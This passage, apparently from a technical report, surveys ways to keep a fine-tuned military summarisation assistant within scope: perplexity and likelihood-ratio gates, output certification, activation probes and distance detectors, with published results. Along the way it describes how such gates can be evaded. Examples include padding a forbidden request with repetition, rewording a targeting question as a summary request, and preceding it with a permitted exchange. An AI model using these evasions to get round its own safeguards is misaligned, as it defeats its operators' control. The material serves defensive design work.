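Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, showed which changes perplexity detects by comparing the input's perplexity under a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the top probability of a RoBERTa classifier. They distinguished background shift, in which the style or domain changes but the task stays the same, from semantic shift, such as inputs from a class that the classifier never learned.

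Perplexity detected unfamiliar text better than top probability on 11 of 12 background shifts. With film reviews as the familiar text and business reviews as the unfamiliar text, perplexity had an AUROC of 98.7, compared with 57.5 for top probability. Top probability did better on both semantic shifts. When the unfamiliar texts were news stories from categories missing from training, its AUROC was 78.9, compared with 60.2 for perplexity.

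For the brigade, the allied battalion's format is mainly a background shift and the convoy question is mainly a semantic shift, so a perplexity gate would tend to refuse the permitted request and pass the forbidden one. The refusal might also be unnecessary, because the model might handle the unfamiliar format well. In the film-review test, the classifier was at least as accurate on business reviews (94.4%) as on film reviews (93.8%), even though perplexity marked the business reviews as unfamiliar.

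Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Arora, Huang and He found that repetition greatly raises the probability a language model gives to a text, so a user might make a forbidden request look familiar by padding it with repeated phrases.

Perplexity also performed poorly when *AP-OOD* repeated the BBC summarisation test in 2026 with four of the unfamiliar datasets. It had an average AUROC of 63.8 and missed 63.2% at 95% acceptance. Entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely across tokens, reached 79.3 and missed 56.3%. *AP-OOD*'s attention pooling, applied to embeddings of the same summaries, reached 96.4 and missed 16.3%.

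The brigade might still use perplexity to flag poor summaries of permitted reports. Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with human ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all the rated datasets, the correlation was 0.300, and adding a distance score raised it to 0.415. Perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on casual dialogues, so it is much less informative about quality on unfamiliar input.

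### The ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

Perplexity is weak partly because it uses one model's probabilities in isolation. A common phrase is probable under almost any language model. The relevant signal for scope is whether fine-tuning on the task has made a text more probable.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, turned this into a score. They began with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about choosing between two possible sources of an observation. Let *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) be the probability of a request among permitted ones and *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*) its probability among out-of-scope ones. For any given rate of false refusals, the detector that catches the most out-of-scope requests is a threshold on the ratio

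*S*(*x*) = *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*)

Neither probability is known. The fine-tuned model, *p*<sub>tuned</sub>, can stand in for *p*<sub>in</sub>, because its developer trained it on the task's text. For *p*<sub>out</sub>, Zhang and colleagues used the base model from before fine-tuning, *p*<sub>base</sub>. Their reasoning was that out-of-scope requests are still human language, and the base model has learned from a vast amount of it. Taking logs gives a sum over the *n* tokens of the request:

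log *S*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [log *p*<sub>base</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) − log *p*<sub>tuned</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)]

In an invented example, the fine-tuned model gives every token in two 10-token requests a probability of 0.2, so both requests have a perplexity of 5. The base model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in the first request, an ordinary fuel summary, and 0.3 in the second, a recipe in plain English. The log ratio of base to fine-tuned probability is 10 × log(0.1/0.2) = −6.9 for the summary and 10 × log(0.3/0.2) = +4.1 for the recipe, so it separates the two requests even though their perplexity is the same.

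The lemma's guarantee holds only if both models match the true probabilities. The brigade's most serious out-of-scope requests would come from a small region of language close to its own logistics traffic, while the base model spreads its probability over every subject. Fine-tuning on fuel reports may also make the words of the convoy question more probable, which would lower the question's alarm score.

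#### Results on distant and similar text

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and with Mistral 7B. To test it on distant text, they fine-tuned the models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and used seven other datasets as out-of-distribution text, including film reviews and the requests in CLINC150. The AUROC was at least 0.995 in every case. A threshold that accepted 95% of the in-distribution texts also accepted no more than 0.9% of the distant ones.

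Raw likelihood, the probability of the whole text under a single model, did very poorly on most of the same tests. With CLINC150's short assistant requests as the distant text, its AUROC was 0.001. The discussion posts are much longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of a whole text, so the requests received much higher likelihoods. Treating high likelihood as suspicious instead would have given an AUROC of 0.999, so this is another test in which text length could account for a high score.

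The next table covers three collections of short requests to virtual assistants, where the out-of-scope requests are closer to the task. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the miss rate at 95% acceptance. The likelihood methods use Llama 2 7B. The last column shows Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which also needs intent labels.

| Test set | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis distance with labels |
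|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960; 16.8% | 0.994; 2.3% | 0.998; 0.8% |
| SNIPS | 0.912; 39.1% | 0.993; 2.9% | 0.978; 12.0% |
| CLINC150 | 0.821; 53.8% | 0.917; 38.4% | 0.982; 9.2% |

The ratio improved on raw likelihood everywhere, but it still missed more than a third of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better, missing 38.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the distance method did much better there because it had labels for 150 intents, which the brigade lacks. SNIPS is also an easier test of near-boundary requests than it looks, because the two intents held out as out-of-scope, checking the weather and booking a restaurant, have distinctive vocabulary, unlike the convoy question.

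The ratio loses part of its signal when out-of-scope text is improbable under the base model too, as can happen with spam. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on legitimate messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991 on Enron's email, against 0.721 for raw likelihood. On text messages, raw likelihood did better, with 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio, because spammers often deliberately misspell words, which makes their messages improbable under both models. Fine-tuning the base model on examples of spam raised the ratio's AUROC on text messages to 1.000. The brigade could similarly tune its second model on forbidden requests, but it would first have to collect them.

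#### Short questions

The test most relevant to a deployed assistant used question-answering models, including MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues treated mathematics questions as in-distribution and general questions as out-of-distribution. When they computed the ratio on the question alone, the AUROC was 0.214 for one set of general questions and 0.130 for another, so the score usually rated these general questions as more in-distribution than the mathematics questions. For a third set, about everyday physical tasks, the AUROC was 0.968.

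They attribute the failures to short questions that contain too little information. The choice of training text may also matter. Developers often compute the training loss only on the answer, as Liu, Zhan and colleagues did with their class labels, and this doesn't train the model to predict the wording of permitted requests. If the brigade wants to use the ratio on requests, it should check that the fine-tuning loss covered the requests as well as the summaries.

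Zhang and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer and then scored the answer, because its answers to unfamiliar questions often go wrong in recognisable ways. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and concluded that there were 30 plants.

Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio for the answer alone, for the question and answer together, and for the answer given the question, and none was best in every case. With MetaMath 7B, scoring the answer given the question raised the two bad AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751, but with a model tuned on legal text it gave only 0.392 and 0.131. Scoring the answer alone gave 0.908 and 0.888 for the legal model. They recommend the answer alone as the most consistent choice, but in their full results it drops to 0.496 for the larger MetaMath model on one pair of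 datasets. A designer would need examples of forbidden requests to choose between these versions.

#### The cost of two models

Zhang and colleagues report no running times, but their design requires both models to process every request. Processing a request is faster than generating an answer because a transformer can process all the request's tokens in parallel, but the gate still adds a full pass through a second model.

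How much memory the gate needs depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes about 16 gigabytes. If fine-tuning changed all of the weights, as in the military models from FitzGerald et al. and Park et al., the gate needs the base model's weights as well, or about 32 gigabytes in total. With LoRA, the gate can switch off the added matrices to get the base model back, so it needs two passes but only one large set of weights. The difference in memory could decide whether the method is practical on a computer in the field.

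If the gate scores answers, the model must write an answer before the base model can process it. This lengthens the delay, and the gate then checks the system's outputs rather than its inputs.

### Certifying the answer

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, also compare two models, but they use the comparison to prove a limit on what the system can output. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The main model *L* receives the request *x* and proposes an answer *y* with *N* tokens. The system releases the answer only if

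log<sub>2</sub>(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where *G*(*y*) is the guide's probability for the answer and *k* sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system abstains.

The guide does not receive the request, so no prompt can change its probabilities. An answer *y* passes only if *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*</sup>*G*(*y*). With at most *T* attempts, the system therefore outputs *y* with probability at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup>·*T*·*G*(*y*) for any prompt *x*.

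In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives each token of two answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the permitted answer and 0.01 in the forbidden one. The base-2 log ratios per token are 1 and about 3.3, so a threshold of *k* = 2 accepts the permitted answer and rejects the forbidden one. With one attempt, the chance of returning any particular 20-token forbidden answer with those guide probabilities is at most 2<sup>40</sup> × 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>−28</sup>.

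That tiny number applies to only one sequence of words. The number of possible forbidden answers grows exponentially with length, and Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all of them is intractable. They instead check the largest bound in a finite sample of forbidden answers, so an answer outside the sample could have a larger one.

The bound is also strict only for answers to which the guide gives a low probability. A guide trained on the brigade's summaries would probably give a recipe a very low probability. But an answer to the convoy question might consist of a unit name, a route and a quantity of fuel, all common in permitted summaries. The guide could give such an answer a fairly high probability, and the certificate would then allow it.

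## How does an activation probe learn where a task ends?

An activation probe is a small classifier that the designer trains on the language model's activations for requests labelled as permitted or forbidden. In the brigade's case, the forbidden examples might include recipes, coding questions and questions about targets. Training gives more weight to the differences in activations that distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones. A distance detector fitted only on permitted requests has no information about which differences matter, so a probe can work better near the boundary of the task.

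The drawback is that the designer has to collect forbidden requests, and the collection will always be incomplete. If the brigade's only forbidden examples are recipes and coding questions, the probe will still score the convoy question, but the score will depend on whatever separated those examples from summaries, which may have nothing to do with targeting.

### The logistic probe

The simplest probe uses logistic regression. For an embedding *h*, it computes

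*p*(*h*) = *σ*(*θ* · *h* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here *θ* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function *σ*, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the alarm score. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to reduce the average of

−[*y* log *p*(*h*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*h*))]

over all the examples, where *y* is 1 for a forbidden request and 0 for a permitted one. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

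Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and training ends with *θ* = (0, 4) and *b* = −2. A request at (3, 0) scores *σ*(−2) = 0.12, and a request at (0, 1) scores *σ*(2) = 0.88. The first number has no effect because its weight is 0.

If half of the training requests were forbidden but only one in a thousand is in daily use, the chance that a request scoring 0.88 is forbidden is well below 88%. Instead of reading the score as a probability, the designer can set the threshold using held-out permitted requests, as for a distance detector.

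A logistic probe on one activation of Llama-3 8B has only 4,097 parameters, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost.

### Combining the tokens

The probe has to combine its token scores into a single score for the whole request. In the earlier example, the last 10 tokens of a 200-token request add the convoy question to an ordinary summary request. The probe gives each of the first 190 tokens a score *θ* · *a<sub>t</sub>* of −1 and each of the last 10 a score of 5, with *b* = 0. The table shows the results of combining these scores in five ways.

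| Rule | Score before the sigmoid | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | *θ* · *a<sub>n</sub>* | 5 |
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *θ* · *a<sub>t</sub>* | −0.7 |
| Maximum | max<sub>*t*</sub> *θ* · *a<sub>t</sub>* | 5 |
| Highest rolling mean | the highest mean score in any run of *T* neighbouring tokens | 0.5 for *T* = 40 |
| Attention | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w<sub>t</sub>* (*θ<sub>v</sub>* · *a<sub>t</sub>*), with *w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*θ<sub>q</sub>* · *a<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*θ<sub>q</sub>* · *a<sub>j</sub>*) | 2.1 |

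The attention rule learns weights *θ<sub>v</sub>*, which score each token, and *θ<sub>q</sub>*, which determine how much each token counts. The example assumes that *θ<sub>v</sub>* gives the same token scores as *θ*, and that *θ<sub>q</sub>* · *a<sub>t</sub>* is 3 for the convoy question's tokens and 0 for the rest. At a threshold of 0.5 after the sigmoid (0 before it), the mean rule passes the request and the other four block it.

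McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared these five rules and one more on Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, which is a different property from scope. Attention and the mean were among the best rules, while the last token did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

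In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on different data to detect sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with a user's false claim. Last-token probes did best and mean probes did worst. The replies in this data followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. The brigade's users may put their instruction before or after several pages of reports, so the designer should test each rule with the instruction in both places.

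### A direct test of scope

The most relevant experiment is the one by Yunis and colleagues, because they trained probes to detect scope itself. They took most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Seven categories served for training and testing:

- sentiment analysis, such as judging whether a film review is positive;
- detection of toxic language;
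- summarisation;
- text completion;
- story composition;
- dialogue generation;
- program execution, in which the model works out the result of a described function.

The data also included school maths problems, question answering, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as writing a recipe. In each experiment, some categories were chosen to be accepted and others to be rejected. Training normally used 2,048 accepted and 2,048 rejected prompts, divided evenly among the tasks on each side, and testing used 256 held-out prompts per category.

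Their probe is a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, which makes it larger than a logistic probe. Its input is the set of layer averages described earlier, about 131,000 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, and its output is a decision to accept or reject. The first layer alone has about 33.6 million weights, so the probe could easily fit accidental features of its roughly 4,000 training prompts.

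Yunis and colleagues compared the probe with five ways of making the model itself refuse:

- A system prompt named the accepted categories and told the model to refuse everything else.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer accepted prompts normally and to give a fixed refusal to rejected ones.
- Preference training used pairs of answers. For an accepted prompt, it taught the model to prefer the correct answer to the refusal, and for a rejected prompt it did the reverse.
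- Circuit breakers, a method that Zou and colleagues devised in 2024 to block dangerous answers, changed the model's activations so that it could no longer produce a coherent answer to a rejected prompt.
- The last option applied fine-tuning first and circuit breakers afterwards.

Circuit breakers work by combining two training losses. If *r*(*x*) stands for the original model's activations on a prompt and *r*′(*x*) for the activations after training, the losses are

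accepted prompts: ‖*r*(*x*) − *r*′(*x*)‖²

rejected prompts: max(0, cos(*r*(*x*), *r*′(*x*)))

The first keeps activations for accepted prompts where they were. The second pushes activations for rejected prompts to a right angle from their original direction, after which the model often repeats the same token.

#### Results with several accepted tasks

In one test on Mistral 7B, the accepted set contained all the text categories: sentiment, toxic language, summarisation, text completion, stories and dialogue. The rejected set contained program execution and maths problems. A second test swapped the two sets. This left question answering and Alpaca as the forbidden categories that no method had been trained on. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method rejected.

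| Method | Text tasks accepted: permitted | Trained-on forbidden | Unseen forbidden | Maths and programming accepted: permitted | Trained-on forbidden | Unseen forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
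| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Every method except the system prompt did well on the kinds of forbidden prompt used in training, but the methods differed on unseen kinds. When the text tasks were permitted, the fine-tuned model rejected only 28% of unseen kinds of out-of-scope prompt, while the probe rejected 91%. But the probe also refused 19% of permitted prompts, compared with 1% for the fine-tuned model. At the probe's rate, a staff that sends 200 legitimate requests a day would get about 38 false refusals a day.

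These figures come from the network's own accept-or-reject decision, so they are not miss rates at 95% acceptance. Adjusting the threshold to cut false refusals to 5% would probably lower the 91% too. The 19% false-refusal rate is an average with a reported spread of 21 percentage points, which suggests that the probe refused some accepted categories far more often than others.

The probe did better when the accepted tasks were maths and programming. It refused 4% of permitted prompts and rejected 93% of unseen ones. Circuit breakers rejected slightly more unseen prompts, 96%, but refused four times as many permitted ones. One likely reason the probe improved is that maths and programming prompts resemble one another more closely than prompts from six kinds of text task do. The brigade's single task is also narrow, which should help, although its allied format adds variety.

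Fine-tuning also raised the model's average score on the accepted text tasks, which the table leaves out, from 0.25 with the system prompt alone to 0.46. A probe leaves the model's answers unchanged. The brigade has already fine-tuned its model for summaries, so it could add a probe, but it would have to train the probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. Yunis and colleagues trained theirs on the original model's activations, with the system prompt in front of every request.

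### Which forbidden examples the probe needs

Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of categories in the rejected set while keeping the total at 2,048 prompts. With sentiment analysis as the accepted task, circuit breakers did relatively better than fine-tuning when the rejected set had few categories, but fine-tuning became much stronger as the number of categories grew. The probe rejected unseen tasks well regardless of the number of categories, but it sometimes refused permitted prompts.

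The results for summarisation are less encouraging. When summarisation was the accepted task, only the probe seemed to refuse permitted prompts, and it did so at a fairly high rate. Summaries start from many kinds of text, so the activations for permitted prompts may be unusually spread out.

Collecting more prompts of the same kinds seems to matter less than collecting more kinds. The probe gave the most stable results when the number of prompts changed, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 prompts. The brigade would probably gain more from 20 examples each of many kinds of forbidden request than from 2,000 recipes.

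In a test of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the probe did poorly on the smaller ones. Yunis and colleagues suggest that smaller activations pack the same information more tightly, so a small probe can't separate it. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues got better results in a small follow-up on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their logistic probes separated science and technology questions from other exam questions with over 90% accuracy at the best layers. All the questions came from one benchmark, so the probes could not succeed just by recognising a different source. But physics and history differ plainly in subject and vocabulary, unlike the convoy question and the permitted work.

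The sentiment-analysis probe rejected fewer unseen tasks when a permitted exchange came before the forbidden request. The earlier exchange probably dilutes the evidence from the later request, because the probe averages activations over the whole input. Yunis and colleagues designed this sequence as an attack, but ordinary users also ask for a permitted summary and then ask another question.

### Accepting only news summaries

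Yunis and colleagues came closest to a boundary test in an experiment on what they call precise scoping. They accepted a single task from a category and treated the other tasks in it as forbidden. For example, the model could summarise news but not other kinds of text. One version of the training data included these forbidden tasks, and another left them out.

Almost all methods learned to reject the other summarisation tasks when the training data included them. When it didn't, the probe and the methods based on circuit breakers still did well, but fine-tuning and preference training did not reject these tasks reliably. The probe was again the only method that refused any permitted news summaries.

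This is good evidence that a probe can learn a boundary finer than "summaries against everything else", but weaker evidence that it can learn the brigade's boundary. The summarisation category had only four tasks, each from a different dataset, and no forbidden task used the accepted task's dataset. Each task also had its own instruction. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the source texts or the instruction's wording, without detecting what the user wants done.

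A closer test would attach both a permitted request and a forbidden one to each of the brigade's reports, so that neither the report's length nor its vocabulary could separate them. Bajwa and Poesio used matched pairs like this in training. For deception, they gave the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They applied their probe only to the statement, so any difference it detected had to come from the instruction's effect on the model's activations. The brigade could write its forbidden examples the same way, starting from reports it already has.

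### Probes on data from a new source

Most other studies of probes concern properties such as malice or high stakes. Their error rates do not apply to probes for scope, but they show how much worse a probe can perform on input from a source missing from its training data.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using examples written by GPT-4o. They removed examples whose label could be guessed from a single word, such as "minor", and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations with real users and transcripts of models using tools. The probes' average AUROC on these datasets was above 0.91. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best separate language model.

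Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new source improved the probes noticeably. The brigade would therefore benefit from labelling some real requests after deployment, even if it had to invent the examples in its first training set.

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each probe on held-out data from its training source and on data from other sources. The sycophancy probe in the table scores an activation by its position along the line between the two classes' average activations. The other probes use logistic regression.

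| Property | Rule | AUROC, same source | AUROC, new source | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Mean | 0.993 | 0.774 | Conversations between people and an assistant |
| High stakes | Attention | 0.996 | 0.755 | The same conversations |
| Deception | Mean | 1.000 | 0.706 | Role-play scenarios |
| Sycophancy | Last token | 0.976 | 0.879 | Arithmetic claims |

The probe's accuracy fell more when the new data differed more from the training data. It fell slightly on the arithmetic claims, which kept the training template. The probe lost most of its accuracy on the role-play scenarios, where deception depended on what the assistant said, whereas in the training pairs it depended on the instruction before an identical statement.

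On the same conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio think model size probably explains the difference, though it may not explain all of it. They also report that the earlier probe averaged 0.887 over its test sets when trained on an 8-billion-parameter model. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because that average covers several datasets and the two groups chose their layers differently. A military model that runs on a computer in the field is more likely to be the smaller size.

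#### Learning the phrasing

A probe may fail on a new source because it has learned how the forbidden examples were worded. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with probes for malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data from the training sources, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unseen malicious collections, depending on the model and the training data.

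These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so some of the fall could come from a general shift in the scores on new data. In that case, the probe might still rank malicious requests above harmless ones. But three further experiments suggest that the probe relies on superficial cues.

In the first experiment, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had accuracies of 84% to 100% on the original sources, with most above 95%, so the activations added little information beyond the wording. The second experiment replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless sentences correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that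 contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

McKenzie and colleagues found the same weakness in hand-written examples. Their probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned "emergency exit doors". Removing the word "emergency" changed the classification.

Permitted reports on military logistics often mention strikes, enemy fire or destroyed vehicles, so a probe that had learned to react to those words would block requests for ordinary summaries. A probe that had learned the form of a question could instead let a forbidden request through. It might block "which enemy fuel convoy should be struck first?" but pass a similar request worded as a summary, such as "summarise the reports, listing enemy fuel convoys in the order we should strike them".

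#### Longer requests

A probe that works well on short examples can also fail on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

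A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. An attention probe still missed 88% of the long attacks, because a softmax over so many tokens can dilute the few that matter. A probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed just 0.4% of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. The best compromise applied attention within windows of 10 tokens and kept the highest result, which missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

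Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar error rates but took 22 times the resources to train. The brigade's reports are far shorter than a million tokens, so its designer could probably include requests of realistic length in the training set.

Kramár and colleagues also tested harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past breach worked. Their chosen probe had been trained on similar questions but still flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

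#### Leaving out one source at a time

A designer can measure this kind of failure before deployment by training on all sources but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each source. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) did this with 13 sets of malicious and harmless prompts. They also cite earlier work by Fomin in which testing on ordinary held-out data overstated the AUROC of malicious-input classifiers by 8 to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

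Changing what the probe reads reduced the loss. After the user's request, the system adds a short instruction that asks the model to classify the input. The probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction, and the system removes the instruction before the model answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average AUROC on left-out sources by 3.8 points, and on one source from 81 to 91. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain was smaller on a model whose probe was already accurate.

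The brigade could run the same test for scope by dividing its forbidden examples into kinds, such as recipes, coding, personnel questions and targeting, and leaving one kind out of training. If it leaves out targeting, the result estimates how often the gate would miss requests near the scope boundary that its designer had not anticipated.

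## How much better are detectors on distant requests than on near-boundary ones?

In the most direct comparison, a distance detector on an untuned language model let through almost no distant text, but it let through 57% of the forbidden requests on the same subject as the permitted ones. Liu, Zhan and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's open models, with the detector set to accept 95% of permitted requests. Those models are several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date, but the design is still useful because it applies the same detectors to both kinds of request.

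### The LLaMA tests

For the distant tests, Liu and colleagues treated one dataset as the permitted task and other datasets as out-of-distribution. The permitted task was either to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, or to sort 20 Newsgroups posts by topic. The out-of-distribution text included general-knowledge questions, image captions and pairs of sentences written for tests of logical inference.

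The near-boundary tests used the banking and travel requests in CLINC150, two domains with 15 intents each. The tests treated half of the intents as permitted and the other half as forbidden, so a request to transfer money might be permitted while a question about an account balance was forbidden.

The tests covered models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. The models were tested first frozen, with their original weights, and then after fine-tuning with LoRA to write the name of the correct class. The distance scores used the last token's activation as the embedding. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the miss rate at 95% acceptance.

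| Model and score | Film reviews (distant) | Newsgroups (distant) | Banking (near) | Travel (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B frozen, Mahalanobis | 0.991; 0% | 0.997; 0% | 0.896; 56.8% | 0.895; 68.0% |
| 65B frozen, Mahalanobis | 0.991; 0.7% | 1.000; 0% | 0.951; 25.5% | 0.959; 18.2% |
| 7B fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 0.993; 0.4% | 0.995; 0.3% | 0.958; 23.1% | 0.980; 4.5% |
| 7B frozen, energy | 0.368; 93.0% | 0.571; 78.4% | 0.722; 81.8% | 0.637; 91.2% |
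| 7B fine-tuned, energy | 0.961; 18.9% | 0.968; 11.4% | 0.930; 22.5% | 0.948; 11.2% |

Larger models did better near the boundary, though not consistently. On banking requests, the Mahalanobis miss rate was 41% for the 13-billion-parameter model, 47% for the 30-billion one and 26% for the largest. Liu and colleagues needed four data-centre processors to run the largest model and only one for the smallest. Fine-tuning the smallest model brought its miss rate down to 23%, so it did at least as well as the largest, which was nine times its size but not fine-tuned. The brigade should not expect the same gain, because its model is trained to write summaries rather than name intents.

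Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the energy score. The frozen model had not learned to answer with class names, so the logits for those names were not very informative. Its energy AUROC on film reviews was 0.368, so it usually gave permitted sentences the higher alarm scores. After fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.961. The fine-tuned energy score was also nearly as good on near-boundary requests as on distant ones, missing 22.5% of out-of-scope banking requests and 18.9% of text unrelated to film reviews. The gap was small only because energy did much worse than Mahalanobis distance on the unrelated text.

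#### Cosine distance with few examples

Cosine distance was often better than Mahalanobis distance near the boundary. With the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, cosine distance missed 14.7% of the forbidden banking requests, compared with 23.1% for Mahalanobis distance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the spread of LLaMA's embeddings. In the frozen 7-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between two banking requests was 0.55. In RoBERTa it was 0.999, so the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction and cosine distance barely distinguished them. LLaMA's embeddings were still far from evenly spread, since an even spread would give an average near 0.

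Cosine distance also needed fewer examples. The table shows results on banking requests when fine-tuning and the detector both used only a few examples of each permitted intent.

| Examples per intent | Cosine: AUROC; miss rate | Mahalanobis: AUROC; miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905; 51.0% | 0.500; 100% |
| 5 | 0.962; 25.5% | 0.863; 61.4% |
| 10 | 0.968; 15.7% | 0.937; 42.4% |
| All | 0.964; 14.7% | 0.958; 23.1% |

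Mahalanobis distance fails with one example per intent because a single point has no spread to measure. With cosine distance, ten examples worked almost as well as the full set, so collecting more permitted requests would have done little to close the remaining gap.

#### Compression for small computers

A model that must run on a computer in the field often needs compression. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 14 at 16 bits and 7 at 8 bits.

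Liu and colleagues compressed the frozen 7-billion-parameter model and repeated the film-review test. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.990 at 16 bits and to 0.955 at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the detector ranked 4.5% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.9% before compression. The AUROC for cosine distance fell from 0.990 to 0.960.

The near-boundary tests were not repeated on compressed models, so the loss on near-boundary requests could be larger or smaller. A designer who develops a gate on a full-size model should refit the detector on the compressed version and retest it on both distant and near-boundary requests.

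### Why an AUROC of 0.9 can go with a 57% miss rate

The AUROC of 0.896 and the 56.8% miss rate on banking requests belong to the same detector, and both are correct. Let *m*(*a*) be the miss rate when the threshold accepts a share *a* of permitted requests. Then, ignoring ties,

AUROC = 1 − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *m*(*a*) d*a*

The integral is the average miss rate over every possible acceptance level, here 10.4%. Most of those levels are useless to a headquarters, because nobody would keep a gate that refused half of all permitted requests. An invented breakdown shows how the low average can arise:

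- from 0 to 80% acceptance, the average miss rate is 3%;
- from 80% to 95%, it is 30%;
- from 95% to 100%, it is 70%.

Weighting these by the width of each range gives 2.4 + 4.5 + 3.5 = 10.4%. The detector looks good on average because it does well at settings the brigade would never choose.

A few unusual permitted requests, such as summaries in the ally's format, can have an even stronger effect. If 6 of 100 permitted requests score above all the forbidden ones and the other 94 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.94, but the miss rate at 95% acceptance is 100%.

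The same thing happens with real detectors. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested an image detector called ODIN on pictures of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.899, almost the same as LLaMA's on banking requests, and it missed 50.9% of the pictures at 95% acceptance. On another set of unfamiliar pictures, where its AUROC was 0.991, it missed 4.3%.

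#### Two rates with the same name

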